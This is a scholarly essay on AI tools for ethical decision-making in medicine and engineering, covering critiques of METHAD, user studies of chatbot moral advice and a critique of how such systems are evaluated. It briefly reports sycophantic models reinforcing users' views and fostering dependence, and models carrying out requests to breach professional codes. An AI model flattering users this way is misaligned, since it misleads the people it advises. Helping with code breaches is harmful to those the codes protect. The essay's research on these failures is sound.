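Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, are the most sympathetic of these critics. They think METHAD could make committees more transparent, even when a committee rejects its advice. People often have a strong moral intuition without knowing where it came from. If the program shows how much weight it gave to autonomy and the committee thinks this was too much, the members have to explain why and can then give the patient that explanation.

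They are less hopeful about accuracy. A program that looks for lung cancer can outperform radiologists because it trains on scans whose correct diagnosis became known later, including some that radiologists had misread. METHAD has no such later diagnosis and trains on the kind of judgment it is supposed to inform, so at best it can match the committees.

They allow that combining the judgments of many committees could get around this limit. Suppose three committees each reach the right decision in 80% of cases and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But committees read the same textbooks and tend to have similar members. If they all undervalue the same thing, adding more committees won't correct the error.

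The cases that most need advice may also differ from those in textbooks. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues mention Charlie Gard, a British baby whose parents and doctors disagreed about his treatment. It is fairly clear that an unconscious adult should have a painful operation that will probably save her life. But a program can't learn from that case whether the same trade-off holds in a much less clear one, such as putting a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

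For such cases, they suggest that the program could instead show that treatment should stop if certain factors get more weight and continue if others do. In the invented map used earlier to explain METHAD, changing only the weight on autonomy reversed the advice to treat a patient who refused. Either result alone would reflect only what the program's training happened to produce, but seeing both shows a doctor that the decision depends on how much a refusal should count.

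Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also propose training a program on a very large number of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases. It could then combine more factors in a complicated case than anyone can keep in mind at once. But this proposal assumes that considerations combine in hard cases as they do in easy ones, the same assumption they questioned in METHAD.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of METHAD's inputs are subjective, so different users would get different advice about the same patient. They also argue that METHAD is biased towards intervention, partly because its output has no neutral midpoint. Taken literally, this point is weak, because the missing midpoint matters only when the output is exactly 0.5, which counts as approval. It is stronger as a request for a range in which the program gives no recommendation.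 They also attribute the bias to METHAD considering good and bad outcomes separately, which counts consequences twice, while leaving out fairness.

In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) argue that omitting justice is unethical in itself, since unequal access to care affects nearly every clinical decision. METHAD's builders had left such matters to the user. That would be reasonable if users remembered to consider them, but users can't tell from a score of 0.8 that the program ignored other patients who might need the bed.

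Rahimzadeh and colleagues also reject the builders' suggestion that machines might one day replace human judgment in some settings, such as emergencies with too many decisions for people to make. They want programs to support people instead. But they also cite research by Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight can give a flawed algorithm legitimacy when the overseers are ineffective. If he is right, leaving the final decision to a doctor is a safeguard only if she is in a position to disagree with the program.

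In another commentary, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou call METHAD a classic example of "technical sweetness", the appeal of a problem that is satisfying to solve. They complain that the team never explained why ethical decisions need such a tool.

In their reply in *Clinical Ethics*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) separate criticism of how they developed METHAD from the general question of whether anyone should use such systems, which they had wanted people to debate. Meier is cautious on that question in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*. He says that the team never intended to build a product to replace human decisions, and that machine intelligence is not yet good enough to judge real patients' cases. This partly answers the charge of technical sweetness, because people can discuss a working prototype more precisely than an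 imaginary one, but it doesn't explain what problem the tool would solve in hospitals.

One possible answer is that such tools could widen access to ethics support. In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 44 publications and found hopes that the tools would help small hospitals and primary care, where ethics services are scarce. The bioethicist Craig Klugman told Relias Media that small hospitals are also where software is most likely to replace a human ethicist, because it costs much less than a salary. A tool sold to help ethicists could therefore be used in a hospital that has no ethicist.

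### Responsibility, skill, context and the patient's voice

One argument against letting a program make moral decisions is that whoever makes them must be able to answer for them, and a program cannot. Klugman says that no AI will ever have to live with having ended a life. According to BioEdge (2025), the philosopher Robert Sparrow likewise argues that moral decisions involve a personal responsibility that scientific questions do not. On this view, we might let a program calculate financial risks for us, but we remain responsible for our moral dilemmas.

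Even if both premises are true, they count only against letting a program decide. They rule out advice only if a doctor who follows advice has not really decided. That is false of a doctor who asks a colleague, understands the answer and agrees with it. It is closer to true of a doctor who can tell the patient's wife only that the computer gave 0.19. The argument is therefore strong against programs that give only a score, but weak against programs that give reasons the doctor can understand and accept. Meier adds that it is unsettled whether the programmers or the hospital staff would be legally liable for bad advice.

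Later tests can often confirm a diagnosis, but nothing comparable confirms that accepting a refusal was right, which is why people want someone who can defend that decision. This difference counts against a possible reply that Tod Chambers raises in his commentary on METHAD, that since a patient with mysterious symptoms may not care what kind of intelligence found the cause, perhaps it shouldn't matter what kind resolves a moral problem.

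Some of the publications in Benzinger and colleagues' review warn that doctors develop ethical sensitivity by struggling with difficult cases, and will lose the chance if a program does the work. It is plausible that doctors learn this way, but whether a program takes over the work depends on its output. A doctor who gets three precedents has to read and compare them, and may get more practice than she would have had alone, while one who gets a verdict may get none. The program should also be compared with what would happen without it, which on a busy ward may be a quick decision with no analysis. Other authors in the review expect these tools to improve ethical competence, so the disagreement is partly a factual one that a study of doctors over several years could settle.

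A third argument is that any fact about a patient can affect the right decision, but a program considers only some facts. METHAD's builders accept this and give an example. If the program's questions left out loss of quality of life, it would learn to recommend any treatment that prolonged life enough, even one that gave a consenting patient another year of terrible pain.

Language models accept a story in the user's own words, but the story may still lack an important fact, and a verdict makes the gap hard to see. An engineer who reads Case 89-7 may notice that it involves no lawsuit while his own case does, but a score gives him nothing to compare with his situation. Klugman gives the example of a hospital ethicist who refuses treatment to diabetic patients with heart or kidney disease to save money. He says a person could see that another value comes before saving money, while an AI can't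 check itself in this way. That is a good reason to have a person review the advice, but a weaker reason to avoid giving it, since a person made the mistake in his example.

One worry about such programs is that statistics about other people will replace what the patient wants. This applies more to the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed program that would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose, than to METHAD, which asks about the patient's wishes and lets the patient help enter the answers. The predictor's defenders reply that relatives often guess wrong too, and that a better guess respects the patient more.

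That reply assumes that a correct guess is all the patient wants. Many people would rather have their husband or daughter decide, even if the decision is less accurate. Even a correct prediction can do harm, since a daughter who disagrees with it may doubt herself just when she has to speak for her father. Giving the family the prediction as one piece of evidence avoids part of this problem, but only if they feel free to reject it.

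### What advice does to a user's judgment

All four arguments depend on how people respond to advice, but only one of the 44 publications that Benzinger and colleagues reviewed was based on empirical research. Experiments with chatbots have since provided some evidence.

The first well-known experiment on how a chatbot's moral advice affects users tested an early version of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that the chatbot sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, then asked them to judge a trolley dilemma themselves. The participants' judgments moved towards the advice they had read, whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a human moral adviser. About 80% said they would have made the same judgment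 without the advice.

This last result is a problem for anyone who relies on users to discount bad advice, because users can't correct for an influence they don't notice.

Showing users the reasons for advice may not be enough to make them reject it when the reasons are weak. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same three researchers found that participants followed advice about equally readily whether or not it came with an argument. This was also true when the advice was attributed to a human. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people follow it to end the discomfort of choosing, and the quality of the argument hardly matters.

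The result may not apply to every kind of case. Most people can think of the main arguments about sacrificing one person to save five, so a printed argument adds little. A doctor might learn more from being told that her patient's fear is treatable. Unlike participants in an online experiment, she would also have to face the patient afterwards. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that a verdict is safe if it comes with reasons.

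Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts closer to ordinary life in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Across two experiments, 1,604 participants got responses about personal conflicts from either a sycophantic model, which gives users the answers they want to hear, or a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who got the sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses as better and trusted the model more.

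In the trolley experiments, the advice could push people in either direction, but here it pushed them further in the direction they already favoured. A builder who chose between outputs by asking users which they preferred would therefore probably choose the one that does this harm.

Giving the user arguments for each side might reduce both effects, since she would always see something against her own view and something against the program's. The trolley experiments can't show whether this works, because each participant read advice for only one side. A suitable experiment would give one group a verdict, another a verdict with reasons, and a third the best arguments for each option. It would compare how much each group's judgments changed from before the advice to after it when the program's preferred answer was bad.

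### When each kind of output is defensible

Material without a verdict suits users who have time to read it and know the field well enough to judge it, as most engineers with a problem at work do. It suits a frightened relative poorly, because they may be unable to use three committee opinions. The program should be able to report that it found no close match, as SIROCCO could, and it should state whose judgments it searches.

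Arguments on both sides suit cases in which informed people disagree, such as Charlie Gard's. They need to be about equally well made, or the program is implicitly giving a verdict. They are unsuitable for a case like Josh's, where a murderer asks for his next victim's address, because a balanced list would suggest that the question is open.

Giving a verdict requires stricter conditions than giving materials or arguments. The question should be narrow, ethicists should agree on the answer, and the user should be able to trace the verdict to reasons and challenge it. Coin and Dubljević propose a similar restriction for machines that act by themselves. They would at first let these machines decide only when judgments of the people involved, the act and its consequences all agree.

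Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe a task that nearly meets these conditions. Their system helps committees decide which researchers may use people's genetic data. It puts the terms of each donor's consent into a standard form and checks whether a proposed study complies with them. Every applicant faces the same test, can often predict the result and can appeal it. The donors have already made the moral decision by consenting to some uses and not others, so the program only has to apply it.

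When a patient refuses an operation, someone has to judge whether he understood the decision and was free to make it. If a hospital wants a program to give a verdict on this, it could at least require the doctor to write down her own judgment and reasons before she sees the program's answer. She might still change her mind for a bad reason, but she and her colleagues could see that she had changed it.

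## Testing an ethics program: what the evaluations can show

Before a hospital asked its doctors to use such a program, it would want evidence that the program works. Builders have offered five kinds.

| Kind of test | System | Sample | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades | Truth-Teller | 20 texts, 5 graders | 2 human texts | 6.3 against 8.2 for reasonableness |
| Match with a board's citations | SIROCCO | NSPE cases | The same program without operationalizations; full-text search | Better than both |
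| Match with a board's citations | ProEthica | 119 NSPE cases | Random selection; embeddings of whole sections | 3 to 8 times the random rate, and better than the sections |
| Agreement with ethicists' choices | GenEth | 28 questions | 5 ethicists | 123 of 140 answers |
| Agreement with ethicists' choices | METHAD | A third of 69 cases, in several splits | The team's ethicists and casebooks | 75% |
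| Fit to training cases | METHAD | The other two thirds | The same | 92% |
| Fit to training cases | GenEth | 6 driving cases | The project's ethicist | All 6 |
| Student learning | MedEthEx Online | 173 students | Extra discussion classes | 69% against 55% of the content raised |

Expert grades measure the quality of an analysis directly. If five ethicists find a comparison reasonable, it probably makes sense to a trained reader. But the grades can't show whether Victor would decide any better after reading it.

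A match with a board's citations is evidence that a program finds what the board considered relevant. Such matches can also show which part of the program is responsible. When McLaren removed the operationalizations from SIROCCO, its predictions got worse. But a match doesn't show that the board cited everything relevant, or that the program improves on the tools engineers already have. NSPE lets them search its opinions by subject, keyword, year and code section. Rauch and Weber describe finding precedents as still mostly manual work, so it would be more useful to compare a program with an engineer who searches that database for an hour than with a random list.

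If a program's choices agree with those of ethicists, this supports the claim that it can predict what these ethicists would choose in similar cases. Zhong and colleagues' survey lists normative and descriptive ethical performance as separate criteria. Predicting the ethicists' choices is descriptive performance, and it is evidence of normative performance only if the ethicists are right. Agreement also doesn't show that the reasons for the choice were good.

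A good fit to the training cases shows that the program's kind of rule or formula can express the judgments it learned from, which some kinds can't. But a good fit is very weak evidence of how the program will do on new cases. METHAD, for example, dropped from 92% on its training cases to 75% on new ones.

Of the five kinds of evaluation, only tests of student learning measure an effect on people. They can show that students who used a program did better at a particular task than students who learned in another way, but not that the program taught good ethics, since a program could teach a bad rule effectively.

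### What 88% agreement amounts to

GenEth's 123 matches out of 140 come to 88%, but some answers would match by chance. Cohen's kappa can correct for this using a figure for chance agreement, which depends on the number of options per question. Anderson and Anderson call the questions multiple-choice. Two options is the most natural assumption, because a dilemma in GenEth is a choice between two actions.

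| Assumption | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, all equally likely | 25% | 0.84 |
| Two options, both equally likely | 50% | 0.76 |
| Two options, and both the program and the ethicists choose "intervene" 80% of the time | 68% | 0.62 |

The third assumption is plausible because tests are often lopsided. In four of GenEth's six driving cases, for example, the right answer was to take control.

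Even the lowest of these figures is well above chance, but that is an easy standard to beat. Most adults, for example, would want a car to brake for a person in the road. Comparing the program with people who have no training in ethics would show whether it had learned anything that only an ethicist could teach.

The 140 answers are also a smaller sample than they seem, because five people answered the same 28 questions. If all five always gave the same answers, there would in effect be only 28 observations. People also differ in how often they disagree with the program, so one person's answers are not independent of each other.

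One way to allow for differences between people is to treat each ethicist as a single observation. Their rates of agreement were 100%, 89%, 89%, 86% and 75%, with a mean of 88% and a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. For five observations, the 95% confidence interval is

88 ± 2.78 × 9/√5 ≈ 88 ± 11,

or roughly 77% to 99%. Treating all 140 answers as independent gives 82% to 93%, which is only half as wide.

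The wider interval is still too optimistic, since it takes the 28 questions as given. About 17 of them were training cases. If we exclude those and the project's ethicist, four people remain, each answering about 11 questions. Only those roughly 44 answers test the program's handling of new cases against the judgment of outsiders.

The published totals also show how close some of the votes were. At least three of the five ethicists agreed with the program on every question, and the 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, so six questions must have split three to two and five split four to one. Because the project's ethicist always sided with the program, the four outside ethicists must have been tied on those six questions. The program therefore had a majority of the outside ethicists on only 22 of the 28 questions.

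Anderson and Anderson mention that a principle's clauses might one day have degrees of certainty, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind the training cases. That would be useful when votes are this close.

### Why two human texts are not enough

Truth-Teller's trial is one of the few that included human work for comparison. The two human texts scored 9.0 and about 7.4 for reasonableness, an average of 8.2, while the program's 20 texts averaged 6.3. With only two human texts, this gap of about two points is weak evidence that people do better.

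That depends on how much the human average would change if two other people had written the texts. Two scores that are 1.6 apart have a standard deviation of about 1.13, so the standard error of their average is 1.13/√2, or 0.8. With only two observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7:

8.2 ± 12.7 × 0.8 ≈ 8.2 ± 10.2

This interval runs from −2 to 18.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, so we can learn almost nothing from the two texts alone about how well people in general would do.

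One can narrow the interval by assuming a standard deviation for the human writers' grades. A standard deviation of 1 point gives an interval of 6.8 to 9.6, which excludes the program's average, but 2 points gives an interval from 5.4 to the top of the scale, which includes it. Two texts are too few to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Adding more human texts would fix only part of the problem, because the human texts and the program's texts covered different pairs of cases. McLaren and Ashley called the trial a formative evaluation, one that guides further development.

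### Faults that recur

The people who built these programs usually also wrote or encoded the test cases. METHAD's team entered the values for each case and decided many of the correct answers. The Andersons' ethicist helped train GenEth and then took the test. As a result, the programs mostly worked on descriptions by people who knew what the programs needed. SIROCCO and ProEthica are partial exceptions, because their correct answers come from a board that had no part in building them.

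Truth-Teller and GenEth each had a panel of five ethicists, one of whom had a connection to the project, so neither panel was fully independent. On a panel that small, one expert with unusual views can noticeably change the result, and a reader can't tell whether the panel left out a whole school of thought.

No independent team seems to have repeated any of the tests in the table. Repeating the GenEth test would have been fairly easy, because the Andersons made the software free to download. Another ethicist could have trained it on the same driving stories to see whether a similar principle emerged.

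These tests also don't show whether the programs help in practice. The students who used MedEthEx Online talked to an actor, and Truth-Teller's graders had no decision to make. Teams used SoDIS on real projects, but there was no comparison group. A program could do well in all five kinds of test and still be useless to a doctor who has only ten minutes, which is too little time to answer its questions.

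### The same faults in tests of language models

Language models have made testing much easier, since a researcher can submit a thousand cases and collect the answers the same day. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models.

| What the evaluations did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Compared the model's judgments with a reference answer | 52 |
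| Checked consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Used cases from real life | 14 |
| Asked whether a verdict was within reasonable bounds | 10 |
| Tested whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |

Their main complaint is that nearly all the papers use cases in which the researcher has already picked out the morally relevant facts. This is the old encoding problem again. They compare it to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%.

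The number of test items can also be misleading. The smallest set in the survey had eight medical ethics vignettes and came from a 2024 study in which an expert panel evaluated GPT-4. The largest had more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. The larger set can measure precisely how a model reacts to changes in that problem, but we may learn less from it than from the eight vignettes about how the model would advise a doctor.

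Snoswell and colleagues also object to reference answers in general. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so a test should assess whether a model's verdicts are acceptable, well justified and consistent, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This is a good objection to scoring a model on Charlie Gard's treatment as if there were an answer key. It is weaker when the question is what a profession's code requires, because a board has some authority to settle that. Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases, and a good test needs some of these, because a program that advises Josh to give the murderer Judy's address has failed, however good its argument is.

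None of the 69 papers investigated whether the reasons in a model's output were the ones that determined its verdict. Graders who reward a good justification may therefore be rewarding text that had no influence on the verdict.

#### Advice from a columnist and from a model

*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* avoids one of the old faults by using questions that the researchers did not write. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they took 20 published questions and answers from the advice column "The Ethicist" and tried to remove differences in writing style. Online recruits, business students and ethics experts then rated the columnist's advice and the AI's. Each group gave the two almost the same average score for usefulness.

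The result is impressive because the human answers came from someone whose job is to give such advice. But the study used only one columnist, a problem similar to Truth-Teller's having only two human texts. It can show that the AI did about as well as this column, but not that it did as well as ethicists in general.

The expert panel was also small. Only six experts rated the advice on an absolute scale, giving 60 ratings, or about three per question. Another 12 compared pieces of advice with each other, giving 5.5 ratings per question. With so few experts, a moderate difference in quality could easily go undetected, so similar averages don't prove that the advice was equally good.

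The raters also judged how useful the advice was, which is different from whether it was right. The researchers found that people trust AI's guidance more as they see more of it, so ratings could rise even if the advice does not improve. The columns were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them.

#### Requests to break a professional code

*TenetBench* (2026) is closer to engineering ethics. It tests language models on requests to breach professional codes, mostly Russian ones, and ties each test item to a clause of a code. Most of the 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode treated such a request as "ordinary work". Turning on step-by-step reasoning made two of the models conform less often, because they began to carry out requests they had previously refused, often with a warning.

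The ranking mainly reflects how readily the models refuse, since they differed very little in how often they carried out a task in a way that respected the code. Suppose an engineer asks for help with a report that leaves out a structural defect. One model refuses, while another writes the report, includes the defect and explains why it has to be there. Both responses respect the code, but the second is much more useful to her, and the ranking won't help her choose a model that responds this way.

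Language models helped produce the test items, and another model judged the answers. This reduces the cost of a large test, but it recreates the problem of builders marking their own work in a new form. If the judge and the tested model learned the same mistaken reading of a clause, the judge will count the mistake as correct. When the researchers extended the test to two English-language codes from other jurisdictions, they checked the judge's verdicts against human annotation and fixed the defects they found. This sensible safeguard works best if the annotators know the profession, because a layperson may misread the same clause.

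Neither evaluation followed anyone who used a model's advice to make a decision.

### A test that would avoid these faults

Suppose a team wants to know whether a program like ProEthica helps engineers to analyse ethical problems at work.

1. **Get the cases from outsiders.** Practising engineers with no connection to the project describe problems from their own work, in their own words, and leave in whatever they would normally mention. The problems should be too recent to be in the model's training data.

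2. **Write variants of each case.** *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) argues that an evaluation can capture a model's professional ethics only through a series of similar but not identical scenarios. In one variant of Engineer A's case, the defects could be merely cosmetic, which should change the program's suggestions. In another, the attorney could "advise" him to keep quiet instead of "instructing" him, which should change very little. A third could omit how dangerous the defects are, to see whether the program asks. All the variants of a story count as one case in the statistics.

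3. **Keep the program the same.** The same paper points out that memory and other personalisation features can make a model answer one user differently from another. The team should use new accounts, record the version of the model and run each case several times.

4. **Compare people with people.** The team assigns engineers at random to analyse a case with the program, with an ordinary chatbot or with NSPE's search page. Everyone writes down a preferred option before starting. The chatbot group matters because an engineer can already paste her problem into one, so a specialised program has to do better than that to be worth building.

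5. **Hide the source from the graders.** At least a dozen outside experts, chosen because their moral views differ, grade the analyses without knowing which tool each engineer used. They grade the reasoning separately from the conclusion, and note whether the engineer missed an important fact or a serious objection. They mark a conclusion as wrong only if they think no reasonable engineer could defend it.

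6. **Decide on the number of cases beforehand.** If each case gets an analysis from every group, the team can compare grades case by case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d points between two groups, at the usual 5% level, it needs about 7.85 × (s/d)² cases, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 1.5, that means about 18 cases for a difference of one point and about 71 for half a point.

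7. **Let someone else repeat it.** A second team collects new cases and runs the same test. The first team's cases can't serve again once they are public, because the next model may have trained on them.

This would cost far more than asking five ethicists to answer 28 questions, and most of the cost is the experts' time. A team with less money could drop the ordinary chatbot group or test for a larger difference. It should not save money by writing the cases itself, because then it would not find out what happens when an engineer leaves out the most important fact.

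The test still wouldn't show what happens at work, where the engineer has a deadline and a manager who wants a particular answer. To find out, a firm could give the program to a random selection of its offices and, a year later, have outside reviewers read the records of difficult decisions from every office. The reviewers would often disagree about whether a decision was right, but they could more easily agree on whether the engineer had known about the relevant precedent, told the people at risk and answered the strongest objection.
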